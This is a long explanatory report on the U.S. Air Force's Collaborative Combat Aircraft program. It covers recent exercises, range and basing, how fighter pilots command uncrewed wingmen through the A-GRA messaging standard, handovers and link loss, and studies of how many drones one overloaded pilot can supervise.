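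In an exercise at Edwards in spring 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit flew and maintained the YFQ-44A itself, about six months after the aircraft's first flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes sorties that refined procedures for deploying the aircraft and keeping it flying in a contested area. Helfrich said that putting operators alongside the people who buy the aircraft created a "tight feedback loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

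In July the unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, to practise Agile Combat Employment, which spreads aircraft among many airfields so that an enemy cannot destroy most of them at a few large bases. Crews practised loading weapons, and the YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed fighters whose type the Air Force did not name, according to AIN (2026). Brigadier General Jesse Friedel told UK Defence Journal that data from such exercises could support fielding decisions earlier than the normal process would.

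Public accounts describe what the unit practised in much more detail than what it found. The most useful findings would be how many people it takes to prepare a CCA, how soon it can fly again after landing, and how often it breaks down, because these would show whether a small airfield could support one.

### Emerald Flag

In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, a larger test exercise that brings together aircraft, networks and command systems. As of 3 December, the four aircraft had only just arrived, so the Air Force had no results to report.

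Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had described the plan in September. CCAs would join older fighters and stealth fighters in an attack on enemy air power and go through the whole chain of steps live for the first time. "It'll be small," he said. Some of the questions were basic, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that Bartlett also hoped the exercise would build pilots' trust in the aircraft.

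Outsiders may not learn much from it, and will find it hard to judge whether the aircraft met the Air Force's goals. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would not discuss the desired outcomes beforehand and would give only "limited details" afterwards, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

### The second increment, the Navy and the Marines

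The Air Force initially envisioned a stealthier and more sophisticated aircraft for Increment 2, but reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simpler CCAs would be more valuable in the Pacific. Nine companies have early contracts, but Helfrich would not discuss the timetable or details. The wargames are also some evidence against Increment 1 if its price is close to $27.5 million.

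Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, originally developed for Australia, is not officially part of the program, but it flew in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, in 2026 with help from the experimental unit. The Air Force's own CCAs went to Emerald Flag months later.

The Marine Corps has chosen a version of the Valkyrie and expects the first in 2029. One of its experimental Valkyries flew at Emerald Flag in October 2024 and sent targeting data to Marine stealth fighters, according to Seapower (2024). The Navy is working on its own CCAs and does not intend to wait for its next crewed fighter. The three services are coordinating their control systems so that a pilot from one could eventually take over another's CCA in flight.

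### Range and bases

Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, roughly twice the CCA's combat radius. Current CCAs cannot refuel in the air, so the crewed fighters leading them, which can, could fly much farther. CCAs defending Taiwan would probably have to take off from Japan or the Philippines, within range of many more Chinese missiles.

The Air Force initially said that CCAs would have about the same range as its current fighters, or slightly more. Thomas Lawhead, then acting head of its planning office, told Aviation Week that later batches would be able to refuel in flight. The December trip from Creech to Tyndall was about 2,870 kilometres, somewhat farther than a round trip to a point 1,300 kilometres away. If the aircraft made it without stopping, their range is respectable, but aircraft on a ferry flight do not have to save fuel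 for combat.

Spreading the aircraft among small airfields, as the unit practised at Creech, would make them harder to destroy on the ground, but it would also spread out the mechanics, missiles and fuel. The Valkyrie avoided part of this problem by launching with a rocket and landing by parachute, while the two CCAs need runways. The Air Force prefers to base its first CCA readiness unit at Beale in California, so it would also have to move the aircraft across the Pacific in a crisis. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* warns that CCAs will succeed only if training, maintenance and facilities develop as quickly as the aircraft.

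### Buying before proving

The production contracts came a month before a CCA first fired a missile, six months before one joined a large Air Force exercise, and about a year before the planned choice of software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives reason to worry about that sequence. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs on one of the Pentagon's rapid purchasing routes began with immature technology, which often delayed them. GAO did not assess CCA individually, so this is only a general warning.

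The Air Force replies that it should field an "85% solution" early and improve it, because operators will learn more from an imperfect aircraft now than from a finished one years later. This seems reasonable for the airframes, since both types fly, the Air Force can shift orders between them, and new software can fix some faults, as it did after the crash.

The argument is weaker when applied to the size of the fleet. Kendall originally assumed at least two CCAs per fighter, and the case for buying hundreds depends on each pilot being able to use that many in combat. If a pilot can handle only one, or the mission software is late, better airframes will not solve the problem. The Air Force can still reduce later batches, but it would have to discover either problem before production reaches 175 aircraft a year.

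## How a fighter pilot gives orders to an uncrewed wingman

A large fleet of CCAs is useful only if pilots can direct them while flying their own aircraft. A pilot gives an order with a few touches on a cockpit display. The order passes through two radios and several programs, which different companies may have written. The uncrewed jet, perhaps tens of kilometres away, then changes course.

### From the pilot's hand to the other aircraft

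The Air Force plans to pair CCAs first with the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, so the pilot will have to give orders while flying. Trimble's *Bashi Tablet Unveiled As Interface Between F-22s, CCAs* identifies the pilot's display as Bashi, a tablet made by Autonodyne. Engineers can add a tablet to an older cockpit without redesigning the built-in screens. The F-22 also has an open computing module called GRACE, which makes it easier to add software for controlling drones, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

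Even the companies developing tablet controls doubt that tablets are the long-term answer. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who tried one in a jet, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, said in 2024 that a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state".

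If the pilot selects a CCA on the tablet and moves its next waypoint, the software turns the change into a short standard message, which the fighter's radio sends. At 500 bytes, the message would take 0.4 seconds to send over a slow link carrying 10,000 bits a second. A video feed of 2 million bits a second would need 200 times that capacity. A pilot who sends tasks and receives brief reports can therefore manage with a much weaker signal than an Apache gunner who steers a drone's camera.

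Mission autonomy software on the CCA reads the message and plans how to carry it out. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. It might plan a route around closed airspace and command a turn to the west. The flight autonomy software then banks the aircraft and adjusts the engine, keeping the aircraft and engine within safe limits.

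The CCA also has to report back. A useful reply would show whether the software has received the order, accepted it, or finished carrying it out. Otherwise, a pilot might take "message received" to mean that the aircraft was on its way, even though it had too little fuel to go.

Frequent reports give the pilot a more accurate picture, but each transmission could let an enemy detect the aircraft. A CCA flying at 250 metres per second and reporting every ten seconds can be 2.5 kilometres from its last reported position. In *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (2026), Liu and Noble, who work on the Air Force's software architectures, say they want to streamline radio messaging, including acknowledgements, authorizations and the frequency of status reports.

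### The interface between the two kinds of software

A-GRA, the government's reference architecture for autonomy, sets the format of these messages. Liu and Noble describe it as a messaging standard independent of aircraft type. It connects the commander's controls, the mission autonomy, the flight autonomy, and mission systems such as sensors.

The aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy and must build the aircraft to follow the standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). Another company can supply the mission autonomy, and engineers can change it without proving again that the aircraft is safe to fly.

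In the most direct test, on 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, took over for a series of tests. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then repeated the tests before the aircraft landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Liu and Noble also cite a flight in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft swapped individual "skills", or packaged behaviours, supplied by two other companies.

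Companies can make some of these changes faster than others. Open Arsenal promises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months", but Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that connecting Hivemind to a new type takes weeks. Both figures are plausible if the first applies to aircraft that engineers have already prepared. In the laboratory, replacing the operator's display now takes less than five hours instead of four months, according to Military Embedded Systems. That should make it easier to replace the tablet if pilots dislike it.

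Smith's *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (2026) reports that the Air Force published the standard in late July 2026. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says the release gives companies the blueprints for connecting their products to Air Force aircraft.

However, programs that use the same message format may still behave differently. Given the same patrol order, two programs could fly different tracks or turn towards an intruder at different moments. Jensen noted that the competing systems are not equal. A pilot who has learned to predict one CCA may therefore have to learn again when the Air Force changes its software, even if the tablet looks the same.

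Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, wants pilots to be able to judge intuitively whether the software's response fits their orders. Jensen wants them to be able to ask a large language model after a flight what the software did and why. That tool is still in development, and it would need an accurate record of the software's decisions, because a plausible but invented explanation could teach pilots the wrong lesson.

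### What a pilot can order

General Atomics announced in February 2026 that an F-22 pilot had directed an MQ-20 Avenger in a test to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol, and engage an airborne threat (*GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, 2026). In a combat air patrol, aircraft stay near an area to intercept anything hostile that approaches it.

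A fighter pilot's commands to an uncrewed wingman leave very different amounts of work to the software. A pilot who moves a waypoint chooses where the aircraft goes, much as an Apache gunner with level 4 control does. An order to patrol is a task command, in which the pilot names the area and the software works out the flying. An order to engage a threat may also involve tactics and the use of a weapon, so the pilot needs to know exactly which decisions it hands to the software.

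Operators can set many of the details before take-off. The Navy has asked General Atomics to extend its mission-planning software to cover the tasks an aircraft can perform, its rules of engagement, and "AI decision thresholds", according to Australian Defence Magazine's *US Navy PMA-281 selects GA-ASI for CAMP project*. A threshold might set how confident the software must be before it reports an aircraft as hostile. The pilot may hear about a threat too late if planners set it too high, and will have to sort through many false alarms if they set it too low.

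### "Guard this area"

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants three CCAs to watch for enemy aircraft coming from the west. The pilot marks an area on the tablet and orders the CCAs to guard it for an hour. The table shows one hypothetical way to divide the work, because the Air Force has not said exactly what an F-22 pilot enters for a patrol.

| Decision | What the pilot specifies | What the software fills in |
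|---|---|---|
| Where the aircraft fly | The area, a band of heights and the time to leave | The route there, the patrol track, speed, and spacing between aircraft |
| Where their sensors look | The direction of the threat and whether radars may transmit | Which aircraft searches which part of the sky, and when |
| What counts as a target | What to report, such as unidentified aircraft heading east | Detection and tracking, comparison with known friendly aircraft, and a proposed identity |
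| Whether to fire | Whether weapons are on hold, and who must approve a shot | A good firing position and a request for approval |
| When to break off | How far to chase an intruder and how much fuel to keep | The latest time to turn for home, and evasion if a missile approaches |

Even the patrol track requires some calculation. Suppose the CCAs fly at 250 metres per second around a racetrack with two straight 40-kilometre legs, one heading west and the other east. At 45 degrees of bank, their turn radius is about 6.4 kilometres. Each leg takes 160 seconds and each half-turn takes 80, so a lap takes eight minutes.

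If the radar looks only forward, a single CCA faces west along a straight leg for a third of each lap. Two CCAs on opposite sides of the track leave two 80-second gaps per lap, while both are turning. Three, spaced 160 seconds apart, can keep one aircraft heading west at all times. If one of them leaves to chase an intruder, the software has to rearrange the other two or alert the pilot to the gaps in coverage.

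A pilot could do these calculations before a flight, but could hardly do them in combat. The pilot still needs to see the result, including any part of the task the software cannot do. A report such as "Guarding area, 80-second gaps" would be far more useful than "task accepted".

Some settings, such as how far a CCA may chase an intruder, are harder to leave to software. With a 50-kilometre limit, the aircraft might turn back just before it could identify the intruder, but with no limit it might follow a decoy and leave its area unguarded. Planners can supply standard values to save time, but then the pilot has to remember them.

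### The demonstrations of 2024–2026

Lockheed and the University of Iowa tested a touchscreen in flights over Iowa in 2024. A "battle manager" in the back seat of an L-39 training jet used it to assign targets to two L-29 jets under software control, which used simulated sensors and weapons against mock enemies. The orders worked, but because the battle manager did not have to fly the L-39, the test did not show whether a pilot alone in a fighter would have time to give them.

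An F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 drone in flight over a test range in Nevada on 21 October 2025, as reported in Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The pilot gave the commands from a tablet during what General Atomics called a "hypothetical mission". L3Harris supplied the radios for both aircraft, and Lockheed Martin (2025) praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" in the cockpit. That praise seems to conflict with Clark's and Atwood's doubts, and neither company published workload ratings that might resolve the disagreement.

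Defense One called this a first for the CCA effort, although fighter pilots had also controlled Valkyries in the training event that Hodges described.

In the Navy's test on 11 December 2025, a virtual F/A-18 served as lead in place of a crewed aircraft. It sent orders to defend patrol areas to two real BQM-177A target drones, which were flying under Hivemind's control off Point Mugu, California. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that the drones responded according to their tasks when two simulated enemy aircraft moved in.

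Simulating the fighter and the enemies let the Navy test an interception without risking a collision between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It also left out some of the hardest parts, such as having the software find a real intruder with radar and having a fighter pilot divide attention between flying and the drones. The Navy and its contractors took 16 months to reach this point.

In May 2026 General Atomics announced a test in which an F-35 pilot commanded an airborne MQ-20 from a cockpit on the ground. The orders travelled through satellites in low orbit. A signal takes about four thousandths of a second to go up to a satellite at 550 kilometres and back down, compared with about a quarter of a second for a satellite in the much higher geostationary orbit. The MQ-20 also sent the F-35 the positions of other aircraft, which it got from signals those aircraft broadcast.

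Airforce Technology reported that the flight lasted three and a half hours. It tested the connection well, but the pilot was in a parked aircraft and could give the tablet full attention.

The first reported case of a fighter pilot commanding an actual CCA prototype came in early October 2026. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, whose software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both CCA types that summer without controlling them. In the meantime, Anduril worked on the controls in simulations and on the aircraft itself.

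| Test | Who commanded, and from where | Uncrewed aircraft | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2024 | Battle manager in the back seat of an L-39 | Two L-29s | Sensors and weapons |
| Nevada, October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | The mission |
| California, December 2025 | Virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177As | The lead and both enemies |
| California, announced February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Not reported |
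| Announced May 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 | Combat tasks not reported |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | Combat tasks |

The October 2026 flight is the strongest evidence so far because it combined a real single-seat fighter with the type of aircraft the Air Force is buying. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the software interpreted the orders in real time, but doesn't give the number of orders, the software's response time, or how often the pilot had to correct it. In each flight with an F-22, the pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft. A pilot leading several will have much more to keep track of, and Cropsey warned in December 2026 that the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data".

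### Passing control from one person to another

A fighter pilot will probably direct a CCA for only part of its flight. A ground crew can launch it and send it to a meeting point, where a pilot takes over for the mission, and a ground operator can resume control afterwards. In February 2026, a ground operator spent more than four hours commanding a YFQ-42A that was flying with Collins Aerospace's software, according to Open Arsenal's summary. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) calls this the aircraft's first semi-autonomous mission.

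In a safe handover, the fighter pilot asks for control, the current holder agrees, and the CCA confirms whose orders it will now follow. Without that confirmation, two people might both think they are in charge, or each might think the other is. The CCA should then reject tactical orders from anyone else until the next handover.

Similarly, in the Army's 2007 simulator study, one gunner believed he was steering a drone he did not control. The mistake would be more serious with a CCA, which may fly close to the fighter at high speed.

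A pilot and a ground operator could also divide control of a CCA. The pilot might choose its patrol area, for example, while the operator kept the power to recall it for a mechanical fault. This would help a busy pilot, but only if everyone had agreed beforehand whose order took priority when the two conflicted.

Trevithick (2026) writes in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are working together on controls so that they can exchange control of drones. Differences between messages are still an obstacle. Liu and Noble write that programs have added their own extensions to UCI, the standard for mission commands, so their systems need translators to communicate. Version 3.0 is meant to reduce this problem with a core set of messages that every program uses.

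A translator can convert the format of an order but may miss part of its meaning. If one service's "patrol" allows a CCA to chase intruders and another's does not, the receiving aircraft could follow the message correctly and still do something its new lead did not want. The core set therefore has to define what each task includes as well as how the order is written.

### When the link fails

An uncrewed wingman that loses contact on patrol could stay where it is, climb to regain the signal, fly to an agreed meeting point, or go home. The right choice may depend on the stage of the mission. For example, going home is fairly safe just after take-off but much less safe near enemy fighters.

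A CCA's software first has to establish that the link has failed. Fighters turn and roll constantly, and as they do, an aircraft's own wing can briefly block its antenna. A CCA that treats the link as lost after five seconds of silence may abandon its task needlessly. If it waits for a minute at 250 metres per second, it will fly 15 kilometres without anyone able to correct it.

If the pilot orders the CCA to break off and receives no reply, the pilot cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. Better software cannot remove this uncertainty, because any further acknowledgement can get lost too. The pilot has to plan for both possibilities, for instance by keeping clear of the area where the CCA was operating.

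A pilot could give orders an expiry time so that a CCA that lost contact would not follow them indefinitely. A CCA told to guard an area until 14:30 would leave then unless the pilot renewed the order. But an enemy who jammed the link would know that the aircraft would eventually leave. Permission to fire could expire much earlier than permission to patrol. Pentagon policy also limits what a weapon may do after losing contact.

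Public accounts of the recent demonstrations give little indication of which of these choices the Air Force prefers. Testers cut the link on purpose in Have Raider II, but the accounts from General Atomics and the Navy do not mention doing so. Liu and Noble include "error-handling" among the A-GRA capabilities they want to test in flight, but do not specify which errors.

Using several data links makes a complete loss of contact less likely. The Navy's planning project with General Atomics combines Link 16, another tactical network and Starlink satellites. Jamming one of them might leave the pilot able to send orders but unable to receive large amounts of sensor data. A CCA also needs instructions for that situation, in which returning to base might be unnecessary.

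### One lead or a shared team

Kendall's planning figure of two CCAs for each fighter suggests fixed pairs or small groups, in which each uncrewed aircraft has one lead throughout the mission. This makes it clear who gave an order and who should watch its effect. The pilot can also plan the flight around those particular aircraft and review their part in it afterwards, which should help the pilot learn what to expect from them.

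The CCAs are vulnerable because they depend on one fighter. If an enemy shoots it down, or the pilot has to leave to refuel, the CCAs may be left without a lead aircraft even though they still have weapons and fuel. The fighter will sometimes outlast its wingmen too, because it can refuel in the air and stay for hours while they have to return to base.

In a looser team with no single lead pilot, several crews and perhaps a command post give tasks to a shared group of CCAs, which divide the work among themselves. A pilot could ask the group to watch an area without choosing which aircraft to send. The group could then replace a CCA that was low on fuel without waiting for a new order.

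The technology for sharing a team of uncrewed aircraft between pilots is at an early stage. In multi-aircraft flights that Stassis reported in November 2026, Hivemind coordinated CCAs as they practised tactics at long range. Liu and Noble are working on messages that let aircraft team up directly with each other. A shared team would also need rules for dividing a limited number of aircraft between pilots who all wanted them.

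Suppose four fighters fly with eight CCAs. If each fighter commands a fixed pair, there are eight possible command relationships. If every fighter can command every CCA, there are 32. One pilot might then send a CCA north to look for missiles while another is relying on it to guard the south. Software could rank the tasks by priority, but someone would have to set the priorities beforehand.

A shared team also makes it harder to say who is responsible. One pilot might request the patrol, another CCA might detect the target, and a commander elsewhere might approve the attack. A reasonable compromise would let CCAs move between pilots but allow only one person at a time to task each aircraft. That would require little more than the handovers the services already want, and every aircraft would still have a lead who knew they were in charge of it.

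## How many uncrewed aircraft one pilot can supervise

Each pilot can keep up with only a few CCAs at once, no matter how a team shares them. Researchers call this limit fan-out, the number of uncrewed vehicles one person can direct effectively at the same time. Kendall's plans assumed two CCAs for each fighter. Trevithick notes that other proposals have ranged from three to eight, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

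### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich start from how long a person can ignore a robot. A robot left alone gradually becomes less useful, for instance because it reaches an obstacle and stops. Neglect time is how long its performance takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand what it has been doing.

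Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a CCA can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Fan-out, the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise, is then 60 / 20 + 1, or four. While one CCA works alone, the pilot can spend 20 seconds on each of the other three and return just as the first needs help.

The formula works only if the aircraft need help one at a time. Later versions add the time an aircraft spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

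Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each CCA waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out drops to 60 / 40 + 1, or 2.5. The pilot could manage two CCAs but would fall behind with three.

Both versions assume the operator has nothing else to do. In the example without waiting, each CCA takes a quarter of the pilot's time, 20 seconds out of every 80. If flying and fighting in the pilot's own aircraft takes half, the pilot has time to supervise only two CCAs instead of four.

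Designers can raise fan-out by making the aircraft more independent or by making orders quicker to give, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It could work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so long that the operator gained nothing. They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, a CCA circling far from the fight would need little attention but contribute little.

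### Why combat breaks the formula

The formula uses average times, but a pilot must also handle the busiest moments of a mission. Neglect time falls as a task becomes more complex. If a missile launcher appears without warning, a CCA might need new orders every 20 seconds, and each order might take 30 seconds to work out. Fan-out would then fall from four to about 1.7, so a pilot who took off with four CCAs would have more than twice as many as they could direct.

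The launcher might also threaten all four aircraft at once. If each needs 20 seconds of attention, the last one waits a minute. An average over an hour-long mission would barely reflect that wait.

Uncrewed wingmen also affect each other, so an order to one may require changes for the rest. Three aircraft form three pairs that could get in each other's way, while six form 15. In an experiment described in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six.

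Pilots can also misjudge how long a CCA can operate alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. If a CCA can operate alone for 60 seconds but the pilot checks it every 30, fan-out falls from four to 2.5. If the pilot waits 90 seconds, the CCA does little for the last 30.

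Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, points out that the older models assume a person deals with one robot at a time. A pilot who can give one order to a whole group could probably direct more aircraft than these models predict.

### What the experiments found

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each of nine simulator studies, eight of drones or missiles and one of air traffic control. Software kept the vehicles in stable flight in every study, so the differences came from how the operator and the software divided navigation and mission management.

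| What the software did besides basic flying | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 |
| Helped with either navigation or the mission | 2 |
| Helped with navigation and, for the mission, mostly proposed actions for the operator to approve | 4–5 |
| Navigated by itself, or did so unless the operator objected | 8–12 |

Cummings and colleagues link the jump to 8–12 vehicles with software that acts unless the operator vetoes it. But in the study with the highest figure, operators supervising 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles still approved decisions about the mission, while software did all the navigation. A pilot might therefore direct more uncrewed aircraft by leaving their routes to software while still approving their targets. The comparison with CCAs is loose, however, because a cruise missile does not return and its operator has fairly little to decide.

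The best number of drones for one pilot to supervise may be lower than the most that pilot can manage. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation of attacks on air defences in which performance fell significantly beyond about five drones. When the researchers counted fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four.

Much higher figures usually refer to an easier job. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but the operator was monitoring their condition rather than running their missions. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots in DARPA field trials, although the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

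### A fighter pilot with three drones

None of those operators was also flying a fighter. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, comes closer to the CCA pilot's job. It builds on a simulator experiment in which nine former military pilots each flew four air battles. In each battle, which lasted up to ten minutes, the pilot flew a fighter and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft.

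Andrews used the results to build a computer model of the pilot. The model rates how much each task demands of the pilot's sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement, then combines the ratings for all the tasks the pilot is doing at once. A total above 60 means the pilot has too much work to do effectively. Andrews ran 1,000 simulated battles for each way of commanding the drones and averaged the workload over 30 of those battles.

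| How the pilot fought | Average number of enemies left, out of four | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without drones | 3.8 | 33.8 |
| Steered the drones, with orders such as "turn left 45 degrees" | 2.5 | 43.2 |
| Gave them general tasks, such as "intercept target 1" | 1.8 | 42.7 |
| Told them to attack, leaving the tactics to software unless the pilot vetoed them | 1.4 | 42.2 |
| Used a mixture of these orders and stayed out of the fight | 1.9 | 19.8 |

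Moving from steering to attack orders cut the number of surviving enemies by more than 40% but reduced the pilot's average workload by less than 3%. Andrews assumed that an attack order took five seconds and that achieving the same result by steering took 40. With 60 seconds of neglect time, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 2.5 for steering and 13 for attack orders. Workload fell so little because the pilot in the model still had to fly, fight and monitor the drones.

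Workload fell sharply only when the pilot stayed out of the fight. Andrews recommends the mixture of orders partly because of this result, but the pilot in that case also no longer had to attack anyone, which more likely explains the drop.

In a sample battle, workload rose above 60 twice, both times when radio messages arrived while the pilot was busy. Gunners in the Army's 2007 Apache study missed radio calls in similar circumstances. Andrews concluded that one pilot could manage three drones if someone or something took over part of the communications.

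That conclusion may be optimistic because the model left out unexpected events and assumed that all pilots were equally skilled. It also compared one fighter with a team of four aircraft, so it cannot show whether drones are better than human wingmen. Andrews cites an earlier model of a Predator pilot who did not also have to fly a crewed aircraft. In that model, one or two drones were easy to handle in quiet conditions, but three or more became unmanageable when the mission was busy.

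Two or three capable CCAs therefore seem realistic for a pilot who is also fighting. Supervising eight would probably require the pilot to stay back and leave nearly all the flying and tactics to software. The F-22 flights of 2025 and 2026 do not help settle the number because each involved only one uncrewed aircraft.

### The Army's workload studies

The Army commissioned a study of whether crews of two planned helicopters, including the scout it later cancelled, would have too much to do. *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2020) identified seven features likely to affect workload, including directing drones launched from the helicopter, combining data from many sensors, and managing several levels of autonomy.

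They also warn that giving a task to software does not remove all the work, because the crew still has to follow what the software is doing, check that it is working and anticipate what it will do next. This would help explain why more autonomy reduced workload so little in Andrews's model.

Ernst and colleagues nevertheless judged the Army to be on track to prevent overload serious enough to compromise missions. They made this forecast before anyone had tested a crew in the finished helicopters, basing it on projected workload and the expected results of research programs, which they urged the Army to fund fully.

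*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) predicts that the Army pilot will also become a "mission manager" who directs small drones and uses data from many sensors. It recommends testing new cockpit aids in unusual and mentally demanding situations, with several measures of workload and awareness. The Army's 2026 demonstration in Morocco, in which one soldier on the ground controlled three munitions, falls well short of that kind of testing.

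### How an overloaded pilot loses authority

Even when the rules leave a decision to the pilot, the pilot can lose control of it if several aircraft need attention at once. Suppose four CCAs each send a proposal at the same moment, and the pilot needs ten seconds to check each one. If the software must wait for approval, the last proposal sits for 30 seconds before the pilot looks at it. The pilot can save time by approving it unread, but then the software has in effect made the decision.

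If the software instead acts unless the pilot objects within 15 seconds, the pilot has time to check only one proposal properly, and the other three go ahead, sensible or not. An overloaded pilot who does nothing therefore permits the action under this rule, but would block it if the software had to wait for approval.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on software without checking it, suggests that pilots would often approve proposals without reading them. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunlap in which a system asked operators to accept or reject each plan from combat drones. The operators had fallen into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they attacked more things that were not targets. Requiring approval did not prevent the problem.

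If software makes 40 proposals in a mission and 38 are right, a pilot who accepts them all will rarely see a bad result. Checking each one for ten seconds would take nearly seven minutes. As the software becomes more reliable, each check is less likely to find an error, so pilots may become worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

In the best-known military case, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice and did not. Cummings and colleagues treat this as automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training, so even a sceptical operator might have missed the error in 15 seconds.

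Other experiments show that operators tend to ignore software they have found unreliable, which adds to their work. In studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, operators who had to approve each action performed better and understood the situation better than those who could only veto actions. In the simulated attacks on air defences, operators with a low workload did well whatever kind of decision aid they had.

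An approval rule is therefore useful, but it protects the pilot's authority only if the pilot has time to check what they are approving. Overload matters most for identifying targets, because a wrong identification can look like a right one on a small display. It probably matters least for routes and sensor pointing, where software can often correct a poor choice later.

### Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey told I/ITSEC, a military simulation and training conference, that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He was speaking generally, but then warned that with CCAs and other uncrewed systems, people could drown in data "once we get it all connected". According to Trevithick's account, Cropsey gave no test results, so his warning about data was a prediction. It still deserves weight because his office buys the aircraft and he has little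 reason to exaggerate their problems.

Cropsey's main remedy was a simpler display, which he compared to a phone: extremely complex inside but easy to use. He wanted software to gather data from many sensors and leave the pilot with a few largely intuitive decisions about where to point, what to shoot and where to go.

This would save time, but the software would have to select what to leave out. A pilot can read a symbol marked "hostile" more quickly than the radar track and radio signals behind it, but can't tell from the symbol whether the identification is weak. A display could reduce this problem by showing a confidence level for each identification and letting the pilot open the evidence when there is time.

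Software can also advise the operator. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an advising program significantly improved the team's performance without raising the operators' mental load. Participants thought the program would let them manage more drones, but the study did not measure this. Such advice could encourage automation bias if operators stopped questioning it.

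Software could also detect when a pilot is overloaded. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes an experiment that used physical signs to estimate people's workload as they flew a simulated aircraft while drones interrupted them with pictures to search for survivors. A CCA's software could use such an estimate to hold back minor requests until the pilot was less busy, but it would need to distinguish minor requests from important ones very reliably.

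### More people or more autonomy

A second crew member could direct the CCAs with nearly full attention while the pilot flew, as in the 2024 test over Iowa, when a battle manager sat in the back seat of a training jet. But the F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, so the Air Force would have to use other aircraft, such as the two-seat F-15E, which enemy radar can detect much more easily.

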